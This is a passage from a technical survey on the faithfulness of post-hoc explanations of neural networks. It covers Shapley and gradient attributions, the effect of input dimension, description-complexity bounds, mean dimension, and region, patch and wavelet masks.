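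Now suppose someone uses the score to decide whether the output rises or falls. Let $p$ be the chance of a correct answer for a rising model and $q$ the chance for a falling one, each in the worst case. Since the same score can come from either model,

$$p + q \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin also gives $p + q = 1$. For the same reason, a score of zero for a variable doesn't show that the model ignores it.

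This is a worst-case result, and a user who knows more about the model can do better. For example, if the model is linear, the user can read its slope from Integrated Gradients. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found the problem in simple functions, $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable references, the sign of any complete and linear attribution disagreed with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time.

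They then tested small trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. To get the correct answers, they changed one variable at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and ran the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

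The theorem explains why better estimates of SHAP need not help. The scores compare the input with distant references, while the question concerns small changes. But the gradient, which doesn't depend on a reference, also failed on the image data. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data are simpler, so their slopes are a better guide to their behaviour further from the input.

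Later impossibility results rely on other premises. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single variables can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated variables, and that scores for groups can avoid the problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated variables can be faithful, stable and complete (putting all the variables in order). If two variables carry the same information, one trained network may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each network has to change between them, so it can't be stable. This limits claims about what the data show, but it doesn't rule out a faithful ranking for one fixed model $f$.

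### Asking the model directly

The theorem restricts what a user can learn from the scores, not what they can learn from the model. An applicant who wants to know the effect of a higher income can change the income and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this approach for the question of whether an output is sensitive to a variable. They assume a limit $L$ on how steeply the output can change. If a sensitive model is one whose output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$, then $n$ random queries detect it with a probability of

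$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and they never raise a false alarm. For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is $1 - 0.6^n$, so five queries detect a sensitive model 92 per cent of the time.

Direct queries work because they run the model in the region that the question is about. But someone has to specify the question first, including which variables may change and by how much. The number of queries needed also rises quickly when several variables can change together. With the same numbers but ten variables, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 queries to detect more than 90 per cent of sensitive models.

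Mask methods and counterfactual searches also query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues mention that several mask methods perform better empirically than SHAP and Integrated Gradients on many tasks, but note that nobody has established mathematically when the mask methods are reliable.

### From four variables to thousands

A method's failure on a small function disproves a general claim about the method for any number of inputs. If we add 996 unused inputs to the four-variable alarm, the original inputs keep their exact Shapley values, the new inputs all get zero, and the mute switch still ranks first. Neural networks can compute any Boolean function, so some network with 1,000 inputs has this flaw. The example doesn't show how often trained networks behave like the alarm, and a count over all Boolean functions can't show it either.

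Success on a simple function is harder to generalize to large networks. In the door example, a program can try all eight subsets, so a correct answer shows only that the objective suits that function. A search over thousands of variables covers a tiny share of the possible subsets and can miss the best one. A hand-built function also gives a sensible output for every input, while a trained network may respond strangely to a half-masked photograph.

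Tests that plant a known cue in a trained network, such as the white circle that Schinagl and colleagues paired with sunglasses, are closer to real use. They check the search and the objective together on a network with many inputs. But the cue is usually compact and strongly predictive, so it is easier to find than a reason spread over many weakly predictive variables. A method that passes could therefore still fail on other images that the network classifies.

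## Why more input dimensions weaken these explanations

Explanation becomes harder for several reasons when the input grows from the door's three variables to the 150,528 numbers of a colour photograph. Some only add computing time, while others make the explanation less faithful or leave thousands of equally good explanations to choose from. The proofs mostly concern worst cases, and few of the measurements vary only the input dimension $d$.

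### More candidates to search

Each added input variable doubles the number of subsets, which is about $10^{236}$ for an MNIST digit. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of variables, $d$, which raises the number of subsets to the fourth power.

This adds computation, but less than one would expect from the numbers. If the output is a sum of one contribution from each variable, a program can find the best $k$ variables by sorting the contributions. The search becomes difficult when one variable's contribution depends on other variables, as with the two keys, and in the worst case it is $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$-hard. The explanation becomes less faithful only if the search stops early and returns a candidate that fits worse than the best one.

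Even an exact explanation can become too long to read. A network with ReLU units divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, explain a decision by listing the boundaries of the region that contains the input. Each boundary is an inequality that can involve all $d$ input variables. Listing the region's corners may be easier to understand, but a box has $2^d$ corners, or about a million for 20 variables. A region with many sides can have even more, as a hexagon does in two dimensions, although Woods and colleagues give $2^d$ as the upper limit. They consider listing corners practical only for inputs with very few variables, but they argue this from theory and report no running times.

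### More samples to draw

Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, measured how the error of sampled Shapley values changes with $d$. They used support vector regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to training examples. Their similarity measure is a product of one factor per variable, which lets them compute exact Shapley values in time proportional to $d^2$.

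In one experiment, researchers generated datasets with 10, 20, 30 and 50 variables, trained a model on each, and compared the exact values with estimates from a method like Kernel SHAP. For each of 100 inputs, they added up the relative errors of all the variables. With 10 variables, 200 sampled subsets gave a total error of about 0.005. With 50 variables, the error was above 9 with 200 subsets and still above 1 with 10,000. It approached 0.05 only with 100,000 subsets.

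The total error over all variables would rise with $d$ even if each estimate stayed equally accurate. But with 200 subsets, the error per variable also rises, from 0.0005 for 10 variables to at least 0.18 for 50. Relative errors become very large for variables whose true value is close to zero.

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that sampling is unreliable in high dimensions. The $d \log d$ guarantee for Leverage SHAP is more encouraging, since going from 10 to 50 variables takes only about eight times as many model runs. However, the guarantee covers the regression's overall fit, not the relative error of each Shapley value.

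Explanations can also become less accurate when the target function gets more complicated, even if the number of variables stays the same. In another test, Mohammadi and colleagues kept $d$ at 50, with 17 variables that mattered, and made the target function more complicated. Three competing methods then found fewer of the 17. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which introduces a learned explainer for tabular data, attributes a similar decline to structural complexity as well as to $d$. The explainer's average correlation with exact Kernel SHAP values fell to 0.13 at 50 variables, although the number of examples and the depth of the interactions stayed roughly constant, and results varied widely between datasets of the same size.

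### More room to create evidence

A large input also gives an optimizer more ways to raise the output without finding what produced the prediction. As an illustration, suppose that all $d$ inputs equal 1, that the reference value is 0, and that the model multiplies each input by a weight of either $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, chosen at random, and adds up the results. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the score has a typical size of 1 for any $d$. Now let a mask keep only the inputs with positive weights. There are about $d/2$ of them, so the score becomes

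$$\frac{d}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{2}.$$

A mask can also reach a score of 1 with only $\sqrt{d}$ of the positive inputs.

| Inputs | Typical score | Score with positive terms only | Inputs needed for a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 1 | 14 | 28 (3.6%) |
| 150,528 | 1 | 194 | 388 (0.26%) |

The larger model appears to have a much sparser explanation, although its inputs all have equally strong weights, as in the smaller model. The mask accurately reflects what the model outputs when only the selected inputs remain. But in the original score, positive and negative terms offset each other, and the mask leaves out the negative ones. This makes the explanation less faithful to how the model reached its prediction, even when the insertion score is excellent.

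Trained weights are not random, so this arithmetic doesn't show how much freedom an optimizer has with a real network. It evidently has a lot with full-size networks, since EQO could make them recognize almost any requested class in a black image, but Zhang and McMillan did not vary $d$ in that test.

The closest measurement comes from research on adversarial attacks. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) studied how much small changes to the input can raise a network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If each input may change by at most $\varepsilon$, the loss can rise by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Before training, programmers usually give a unit with $n$ inputs random weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{n}$, so that signals neither fade nor explode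 from layer to layer. For a network with $d$ input dimensions, each of the $d$ gradient values then has a typical size proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the sum of their absolute values grows like $\sqrt{d}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this for untrained ReLU networks of many designs, but not for those with connections that skip layers.

One experiment tested whether the gradient's growth with input dimension survives training. CIFAR-10 photographs were enlarged from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, so the largest images had 64 times as many inputs as the smallest but no new information. Convolutional networks with the same number of weights were trained at each size. Their accuracy stayed the same, but the sum of the gradient's absolute values still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and the networks became easier to attack. Training on attacked images reduced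 this growth and, when strong enough, eliminated it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

A network could avoid this growth for enlarged images by first averaging each block of copied pixels, which would leave the sum exactly as it was for the small image. Ordinary training evidently doesn't find this solution. The experiment supports the idea that larger inputs give an optimizer more room, but it measured the effects of small changes to the input, whereas a mask makes large ones. It also did not test any explanations.

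### More fragile gradients

A small change to the input can also alter the explanation while the prediction stays the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, relate this to $d$ with a model that has a single unit, $f(x) = g(w \cdot x)$, where $g$ is a smooth curve. The gradient for variable $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = w_i\, g'(w \cdot x).$$

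If the input changes by a small amount $\delta$, the value $w \cdot x$ changes by $w \cdot \delta$. The gradient for variable $i$ therefore changes by about $w_i\,(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)$. Dividing this by the original gradient gives the relative change:

$$(w \cdot \delta)\, \frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)} .$$

The most damaging change moves every variable by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. Then $w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, and the relative change is proportional to this. If $w$ has Euclidean length 1 and its entries all have the same absolute value, that value is $1/\sqrt{d}$ and the sum $\sum_i |w_i|$ is $\sqrt{d}$, which is 28 for an MNIST digit and 388 for a colour photograph. If one variable has all the weight, the sum is 1 for any $d$.

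The derivation assumes that $g''/g'$ does not change systematically with $d$, and it holds only for changes small enough to keep the approximation accurate. A more serious gap is that the relative change is the same for every variable, so all the scores grow or shrink together and the heat map looks the same. Ghorbani and colleagues divide the scores by their total in their experiments, which would cancel the change completely.

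Suppose a model adds the outputs of two units, one that reads the left half of an image and one that reads the right half. If each unit's weight vector has length 1 and entries of equal magnitude, the most damaging change to the left half alters the left-hand scores by a relative amount proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/2}$. The right-hand scores stay the same, so the share of importance shifts from one half to the other.

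Ghorbani and colleagues tested heat maps on 512 ImageNet photographs. They searched for barely visible changes that kept the predicted label the same but altered the maps produced by the gradient, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues. In one photograph of a lorry, they moved the highlighted area to a cloud above it. Even random changes disturbed the maps, and at one strength fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. The derivation doesn't predict this effect of random changes, because they mostly cancel in $w \cdot \delta$, whose typical size is then $\varepsilon$ for any $d$. The shape of the network's function must therefore matter too.

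They found explanations less fragile for CIFAR-10 images than for ImageNet images and regard this as consistent with their analysis. But the two tests used different networks, and the CIFAR-10 test counted the top 100 pixels instead of the top 1,000, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of $d$.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that both heat maps can be correct, since each describes the gradient at its own input. But an explanation of one photograph may not apply to a nearly identical one. Masks and surrogates depend on the model's behaviour at many altered inputs, so the derivation doesn't directly cover them.

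### More equally good answers

Large inputs often contain the same evidence several times. Suppose a prediction needs ten pieces of evidence, and each piece can come from any one of three features, for 30 features in total. A minimum-size sufficient set contains one feature for each piece, so there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ such sets.

Every one of these explanations is completely faithful, but none is unique. Two programs that test the keys in different orders could return sets with no key in common and both be correct. Scoring each key separately avoids this arbitrary choice but doesn't show which combinations of keys are sufficient. With an empty key ring as the reference, each key has a Shapley value of 1/30, the same as if the visitor needed all 30. If each key is instead scored by how much the output drops when that key alone is removed, every score is zero.

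How fast the number of answers grows depends on what the extra inputs do:

| Change to the corridor | Keys | Minimum-size sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30 | 59,049 |
| 30 keys that fit no door | 60 | 59,049 |
| six keys for each door instead of three | 60 | about 60 million |
| 20 doors instead of ten | 60 | about 3.5 billion |

The counts are exact for these functions, but nobody has counted the minimum-size sets for a full-size image network. Hooker and colleagues retrained networks with 90 per cent of the pixels missing, and the networks still classified most images correctly, so photographs contain much redundant information. But this doesn't show that a network trained on complete images could use any of the possible selections of pixels equally well.

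A short description can also cover a long list of answers. For example, "one key for each door" describes all 59,049 sets, but a method that returns a single list of pixels cannot produce that description.

### Describing the whole function

Some researchers argue that high-dimensional functions are too complicated for short explanations. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) defines an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. The analysis covers Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between inputs.

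Rao divides the space of inputs into small cubes and stores one output value for each. With ten cubes along each axis, a $d$-dimensional space has $10^d$ cubes. For an error of at most $\delta$, the length of this description grows like $(L/\delta)^d$, apart from a logarithmic factor. This is an upper bound, so a shorter description may be enough.

A second theorem, meant to provide the lower bound, states that for every Lipschitz function, an explanation of $k$ bits has a worst-case error of at least a constant times $L \cdot 2^{-k/d}$. This is false for a constant function, which a very short program can reproduce perfectly. The Lipschitz condition limits how much a function can vary, but the proof treats it as a guarantee that the function varies that much. Even if the theorem were true, it would require only about $d \log_2(L/\delta)$ bits for an error of $\delta$, which grows linearly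 with $d$, not exponentially.

Exponential growth is nevertheless real in the worst case, as mathematicians knew long before this work. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) cites the standard result. Vozmishchev (2026), in *Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions*, gives a short proof with explicit numbers:

1. Divide the space of inputs into $m$ cells along each axis, for $m^d$ cells in total.
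2. In each cell, either leave the function at zero or add a bump with a height of more than $2\delta$. This gives $2^{m^d}$ different functions.
3. Any two of them differ by more than $2\delta$ somewhere, so no single description can be within $\delta$ of both.
4. There are fewer than $2^{m^d}$ descriptions shorter than $m^d$ bits, so at least one of the functions needs $m^d$ bits or more.

The Lipschitz condition limits how narrow the bumps can be, so some function needs at least $(L/8\delta)^d$ bits to describe, in any description language. For $L = 0.8$ and an error of $\delta = 0.05$, this is $2^d$ bits, or about $10^{236}$ for an MNIST digit.

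No network that fits on a computer can be this complicated, because its own file describes it perfectly. If a network has 25 million weights of 32 bits each, the weights take up 800 million bits, and a description that long would not help a reader. Rao also proves that, in general, an explanation never needs to be longer than the shortest program for the model.

An explanation of one prediction can be much shorter because it describes much less of the model's behavior. A sufficient set is a list of $d$ yes-or-no entries, and a linear surrogate has $d + 1$ coefficients. The sufficient set covers infinitely many inputs, but it guarantees only that they all get the same predicted class. It doesn't have to reproduce the model's scores or cover inputs that differ on the chosen variables.

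Rao gives a different reason why local explanations are easier. Rao's theorem is that the explanation length needed within a distance $r$ of the input grows only with the logarithm of $Lr/\delta$. This is true up to $r = \delta/L$, because the output can't change by more than $\delta$ over that distance, so a single number describes it well enough. However, a statement such as "the output is about 0.9" doesn't identify the variables that matter. For larger distances, the proof divides the neighbourhood into pieces and counts the bits needed for $L$, $r$ and $\delta$, but omits those needed for the output value of each piece. Once those bits are counted, the worst case is exponential again, since Vozmishchev's bumps also fit inside a neighbourhood.

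Surrogates gain the least from explaining only one prediction, because they try to predict the output for all $2^d$ masked versions of the input. Rao states that for a random yes-or-no function, every explanation shorter than almost $2^d$ bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. The proof works only up to about $0.18 \cdot 2^d$ bits, but for 20 variables this is still about 190,000 bits. Trained networks are not random functions, and SPEX could often predict their outputs from a small number of interactions.

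### Few interactions, but many variables

Perhaps trained networks use their inputs in such simple ways that the worst cases hardly matter. One way to test this is to measure how many variables typically interact. When the inputs vary independently, the variance of the output splits into one part for each set $u$ of variables, as it did for SPEX. If $\sigma_u^2$ is the part for the set $u$ and $\sigma^2$ is the total, the mean dimension is

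$$D = \sum_u |u|\, \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma^2},$$

the average size of the sets, weighted by their share of the variance. For the door, where single items, pairs and the triple contribute 11/15, 3/15 and 1/15 of the variance, it is $(11 + 6 + 3)/15 = 4/3$.

Computing the mean dimension doesn't require going through all $2^d$ sets. Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, replace one variable at a time with its value from another randomly chosen input. They average the squared change in output for each variable, add up these averages and divide by $2\sigma^2$. For images, they vary principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of pixels, because neighbouring pixels are correlated. The table shows their results for three networks trained on CIFAR-10, along with the examples from this section. The values for the examples assume that each item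 is present or absent with equal probability.

| Function | Inputs | Mean dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with random signs | any $d$ | 1 |
| Door | 3 | 1.33 |
| Corridor with ten doors | 30 | 2.9 |
| LeNet-5 | 3,072 | 2.97 |
| DenseNet-121 | 3,072 | 5.55 |
| ResNet-101 | 3,072 | 7.91 |

The networks' mean dimensions are tiny compared with their 3,072 inputs. Hahn and colleagues note that Owen and Hoyt had found the same for other networks. Mean dimension also depends on network size when $d$ is fixed. In ResNet-type networks, it rose from 6.14 with 18 layers to about 8 with 101, then levelled off. An untrained ReLU network with 200 inputs had a mean dimension of just 1.86, so training is not the only reason for low values.

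Low values help surrogates, because a function with mostly small interactions is easier to approximate than an arbitrary one. But 3,072 variables still form about 4.8 billion sets of three, so a method also needs most three-way interactions to be negligible.

A low mean dimension doesn't solve the other problems. The sum with random signs has no interactions, yet it depends on every input and allows a mask to raise the score to $\sqrt{d}/2$. The corridor has a mean dimension close to that of LeNet-5 and still has 59,049 equally good explanations. A function with few interactions can therefore still depend on many variables, and only dependence on few variables would make short explanations both faithful and easy to find.

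The image results describe principal components, each of which can combine all the pixels, so an interaction among a few components may involve many pixels. The results are also averages over a whole dataset, so they are weak evidence of how a network responds to one photograph with half its pixels blacked out.

### Few experiments change only the input dimension

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues came closest to varying $d$ alone by enlarging images, but they had to train new networks for each size. In a smaller test of the same kind, Hahn and colleagues trained a network to imitate a formula with three inputs, then added seven random inputs that had no effect on the formula and trained it again. The estimated mean dimension hardly changed from 1.24. This suggests that irrelevant inputs need not make the learned function more complicated, at least in a small network with plenty of data. Neither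 experiment measured the faithfulness of an explanation.

*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) measured the faithfulness of explanations from a malware detector with 100, 200 and 500 features. Explanations were more faithful with fewer features, while accuracy was only about 1.5 per cent higher with 500 than with 100. But the researchers had ranked the features by how closely they were related to the class, so the added features were less closely related to it than the original ones. The researchers also increased the number of prototypes, the learned examples that the model uses, from 10 to 50 per class. The model produces its own explanations, so the result may not apply to methods that run an optimization for each input.

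Other comparisons are less direct. Labbaf and colleagues measured running time when they resized MNIST digits. SPEX explained less of the variance for long film reviews than for short ones, but long reviews also differ in content. None of these experiments shows how the faithfulness of an optimized explanation changes as $d$ grows while the network's function stays the same.

To test how input size affects the explanation method alone, researchers could enlarge photographs by copying pixels and give a trained network a fixed first layer that averages each block of copies. The network would then give the same outputs at every image size, so any loss of faithfulness would come from the explanation method. Repeating the test on networks trained separately for each size would show how much the networks add to the loss.

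## Explaining with regions, patches and wavelets instead of pixels

If a large input gives the optimizer too much freedom, one remedy is to reduce the number of values it adjusts. A mask can switch whole regions on and off, or the optimizer can search for weights that combine the network's internal feature maps. Researchers have also applied the mask to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels, which leaves at least as many values to adjust but restricts the explanations the optimizer can produce.

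### How much room grouping takes away

In the earlier example, the score was the sum of $d$ inputs, all equal to 1, with random weights of $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$, and a mask could raise it from about 1 to $\sqrt{d}/2$. We now divide the inputs into $m$ equal blocks and allow the mask to keep or drop only whole blocks.

Within a large block, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The block's contribution is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m}$. If the mask drops every block whose contribution is negative, the average block adds about $0.4/\sqrt{m}$, so the total is

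$$m \cdot \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{m}} = 0.4\sqrt{m}.$$

| What the mask can switch | Score it can create |
|---|---|
| 150,528 separate values | 194 |
| 784 blocks | 11.2 |
| 196 blocks | 5.6 |
| 49 blocks | 2.8 |

If neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, the result now depends only on the number of blocks, not the number of inputs. If all the weights in a block had the same sign, the mask could still reach a score of $\sqrt{d}/2$. But the unmasked score would also be larger, typically $\sqrt{d/m}$, so the mask would raise it only by a factor of $\sqrt{m}/2$, or 3.5 for 49 blocks.

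Grouping pixels also shortens the search. A greedy search over 64 regions tests 2,080 candidates, while one over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image tests about 1.26 billion.

### What a region hides

Superpixel methods find one number per region and give it to every pixel inside. LIME does this on photographs, so its map depends on a segmentation made before the network runs. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared four segmentation algorithms on biological images and found that the regions LIME selected varied strongly with the algorithm. Those selected using Quick-Shift, the default, agreed least with the areas people had marked.

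That comparison concerns plausibility, but segmentation affects faithfulness too. *AttributionLab* (2023) ran a controlled test of LIME at two settings. LIME failed at the first setting with one common segmentation algorithm and at the second with Quick-Shift. It passed at both with Segment Anything, a large network trained to outline objects.

The door example shows two ways in which regions can mislead. Suppose one region contains the badge and the first key, and another contains the second key. The first region opens the door by itself, so it is a correct and minimal region-level explanation, but it doesn't show that the badge is essential while the first key is replaceable. *LIMEcraft* (2021) notes that superpixels sometimes contain several objects, especially in medical images and where objects overlap. Regions can also split an object. If a grid line cuts the badge in half, the mask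 has to keep both blocks, along with everything else in them.

### Comparing resolutions under the same score

Low-resolution masks use a regular grid and enlarge it to cover the image. Qi and colleagues ran their I-GOS method with five grid sizes on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. These are the results for ResNet50:

| Mask grid | Values to optimize | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
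|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 0.042 | 0.585 |
| 112 × 112 | 12,544 | 0.070 | 0.594 |
| 28 × 28 | 784 | 0.106 | 0.599 |
| 14 × 14 | 196 | 0.139 | 0.639 |
| 7 × 7 | 49 | 0.161 | 0.663 |

Coarser masks score better on insertion and worse on deletion, but neither trend shows which map is more faithful, because the test inserts and removes units of the mask's own size. Qi and colleagues point out that each step on a coarse grid reveals a larger piece of the image with more of its context, so a slightly lower insertion score at high resolution need not mean a worse map. Deletion is biased toward fine masks, which can destroy a prediction by damaging a few pixels. A fairer test would average the fine map over the 7 by 7 cells and then insert the same cells for both maps.

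Later work suggests that much of the insertion gap came from the objective. I-GOS optimizes only deletion. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes its successor, iGOS++, which optimizes both deletion and insertion, adds noise, and uses a smoothness penalty that allows the mask to change where the image does. These changes left the coarse grid with almost no advantage. The insertion score was 73 per cent on the 7 by 7 grid and 72 per cent on both the 28 by 28 and 224 by 224 grids.

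In the same paper, a network trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays sometimes relied on a printed character in the corner of the image. Grad-CAM's coarse map highlighted only the chest area and missed the character, which high-resolution iGOS++ highlighted. The network still labeled an image "COVID-19" when it showed just the character and a blurred chest, which confirmed the finding without relying on either map. Removing such characters from the data significantly improved the network's performance on new images.

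A program can also search a coarse grid much more thoroughly. The paper used beam search, which keeps several promising candidates at each step, on a 7 by 7 grid for 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For about 80 per cent of them, the search found a set of cells that covered at most a fifth of the image and kept at least 90 per cent of the network's confidence. About 30 per cent had more than one such set, even when any two sets could share no more than one cell.

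Showing people several of these sets helped them predict what the network would do when part of an image was hidden. On images with multiple explanations, their accuracy rose from 57 to 86 per cent, while single heat maps made no significant difference. Participants needed 70 per cent more time, but the gain in accuracy is stronger evidence that the sets are useful than a preference for tidy maps would be.

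### Patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer with 16 by 16 pixel patches already divides a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches of 768 numbers each. The network turns each patch into one token, so the patches match the units it processes, even if their borders cut across objects.

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) tested several explanation methods on these 196 patches. It replaced the patches with zeros one by one, once from least to most important and once from most to least. Each method's score was the area under the resulting curve for the first order minus the area for the second. On ImageNet, the paper's own method, BiCAM, scored 0.382, compared with 0.369 for AGCAM and 0.269 for a method based on attention weights. All the methods ranked the same patches, so resolution can't explain the differences. BiCAM's lead over AGCAM came entirely from removing the least important patches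 first. When the most important went first, AGCAM did slightly better (0.161 against 0.165, where lower is better). The comparison can't show whether patches are better units than pixels, because no method was scored on pixels.

### Starting with large regions and refining them

A method can start with large regions and divide only those that seem to matter, instead of using one region size chosen in advance. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) splits an image into quarters, computes their Shapley values, and repeats this within the relevant quarters down to a minimum size. The region borders are fixed, so they can still cut through an object.

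*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) bases region borders on the image itself. It first builds a tree from the bottom up by repeatedly merging two neighbouring regions, favouring pairs that together have a narrow range of colours, a small area and a short outline. It then works down the tree from the whole image, splitting the region with the highest total score at each step until it reaches its limit on model runs.

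The scores are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for grouped variables. When the method divides credit within one region, every other region on a separate branch of the tree is either completely present or completely absent. This saves many model runs, but it makes the answer depend on the grouping:

| Grouping | Badge | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (Shapley values) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
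| the two keys together | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| badge and first key together | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

In the last row, two interchangeable keys get different scores only because one of them shares a region with the badge.

Rashid and colleagues compared their tree with a plain grid, using the same formula and the same budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 model runs. They also tested LIME and several gradient-based methods. The networks included ResNet50 and two vision transformers, ViT-Base and Swin, each tested on about 600 ImageNet photographs. Averaged over seven experiments, the image-based tree beat the grid on insertion, deletion and overlap with the labelled object.

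This is good evidence of a gain in output faithfulness, since the tree and the grid differed only in the shapes of their regions. However, the averages include one artificial model that only counts visible object pixels, which favours regions that follow outlines. In a separate study, 20 people ranked the maps by how much they helped them understand the prediction. They ranked the image-based tree first in 51 per cent of cases and the grid first in 6 per cent, but this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

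Refinement can also overlook evidence. If a large region contains equally strong evidence for and against a class, the two cancel and the region scores near zero, so a rule that splits the highest-scoring region will not split it.

*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* compares coarse groups with fine regions more directly. In its repair test, TRACE's fine-region masks corrected 255 of 270 answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 from LLaVA-v1.5-7B. A single CoPAIR mask, built from coarse groups, corrected 228 and 248. The paper attributes the difference to coarse groups that mix parts of an object with background and redundant regions. The two searches also differ in other ways, so coarseness may not account for all of the gap.

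However, fine regions take more computation. *PhaseWin* (2026) notes that greedy search becomes especially computation-heavy with high-resolution images, dense superpixels and large vision-language models, while faster searches often lose some faithfulness. Its own faster search also lost some faithfulness in tests on ResNet-101 with 64 regions. It needed 1,750 model runs per image instead of 4,080, but its insertion area was 0.804 instead of 0.841.

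### Weights on the network's own feature maps

Each channel in a convolutional network produces a small map of where it responds to the image. Grad-CAM combines these maps with weights taken from gradients. Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, optimize the weights separately for each image. If $A_k$ is the map of channel $k$, the mask is

$$m = \sum_k w_k A_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}.$$

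The mask is a weighted average of maps that the network already produced, with weights determined by the numbers $u_k$. The method enlarges the mask to the size of the image, rescales it, multiplies the image by it and adjusts $u_k$ to maximize the class score. In the last block of ResNet50, there are 2,048 weights, one for each map of 7 by 7 cells. Although the weights outnumber the 49 cells, the mask is still limited to weighted averages of these maps.

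These are the results for ResNet50 on the ImageNet validation set. The first two columns compare the class probability for the masked image with that for the full image. Fake-CAM is a deliberately useless map that keeps nearly the whole image.

| Method | Average drop | Images where it rose | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opti-CAM | 1.5% | 93% | 0.620 | 0.197 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.2% | 44% | 0.663 | 0.147 |
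| Extremal perturbations | 38.1% | 23% | 0.707 | 0.150 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.8% | 46% | 0.507 | 0.281 |

Opti-CAM does far better than the other real methods on the first two measures, which are close to what it optimizes, but does worse on insertion and deletion. Zhang and colleagues object that insertion and deletion favour small, compact maps. But Fake-CAM has the smallest average drop, so a small drop doesn't establish faithfulness either. They therefore add a measure of how much the probability rises, on which Fake-CAM scores 1.6 and Opti-CAM 68.8.

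A large rise in the class probability is a doubtful sign of faithfulness, though, because the mask has probably removed evidence against the class, as in the sum with random weights. Opti-CAM also raised the probability for 90 per cent of images on the vision transformer ViT-B, so restricting the mask to internal maps evidently doesn't prevent this.

An explanation built from a network's internal maps can still misrepresent the network's internal computation. Opti-CAM chooses channel weights by masking the image, so a channel can get a high weight because its map makes a good mask, even if the network hardly used that channel for the prediction.

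Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a map that covers the object is a good explanation. On VGG16, showing only the labelled box around the object lowered the class probability by 67 per cent on average, while showing everything except the box lowered it by only 44 per cent. A map that marks the object perfectly can therefore miss much of what the network uses.

### Masking wavelets and shearlets

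A wavelet transform rewrites an image as a sum of small wave-like patterns of different sizes, positions and orientations, each with a coefficient that gives its strength. A smooth area needs only a few large patterns, while edges and textures need many small ones. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) uses the transform to separate importance by scale. In its example of an elephant, fine skin texture and coarse outlines matter at the same location, which a pixel map can't show.

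*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) introduced CartoonX, which applies the rate-distortion method of Macdonald and colleagues to wavelet coefficients. Random noise with a similar mean and spread replaces the coefficients that the mask removes, and the inverse transform converts the result back into pixels for the network. The explanation is a simplified picture with sharp detail only where the prediction seems to need it.

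There are as many wavelet coefficients as pixels, so $d$ stays the same, but the optimizer has less freedom in smooth areas. In the illustration with inputs all equal to 1, the image is flat and every fine coefficient is zero, so replacing those coefficients with zeros changes nothing. For a 256 by 256 image and five scales, only about 64 coarse coefficients remain to vary, which gives the mask about as much freedom as 64 blocks would. Textured areas have many non-zero fine coefficients, so they restrict the optimizer less.

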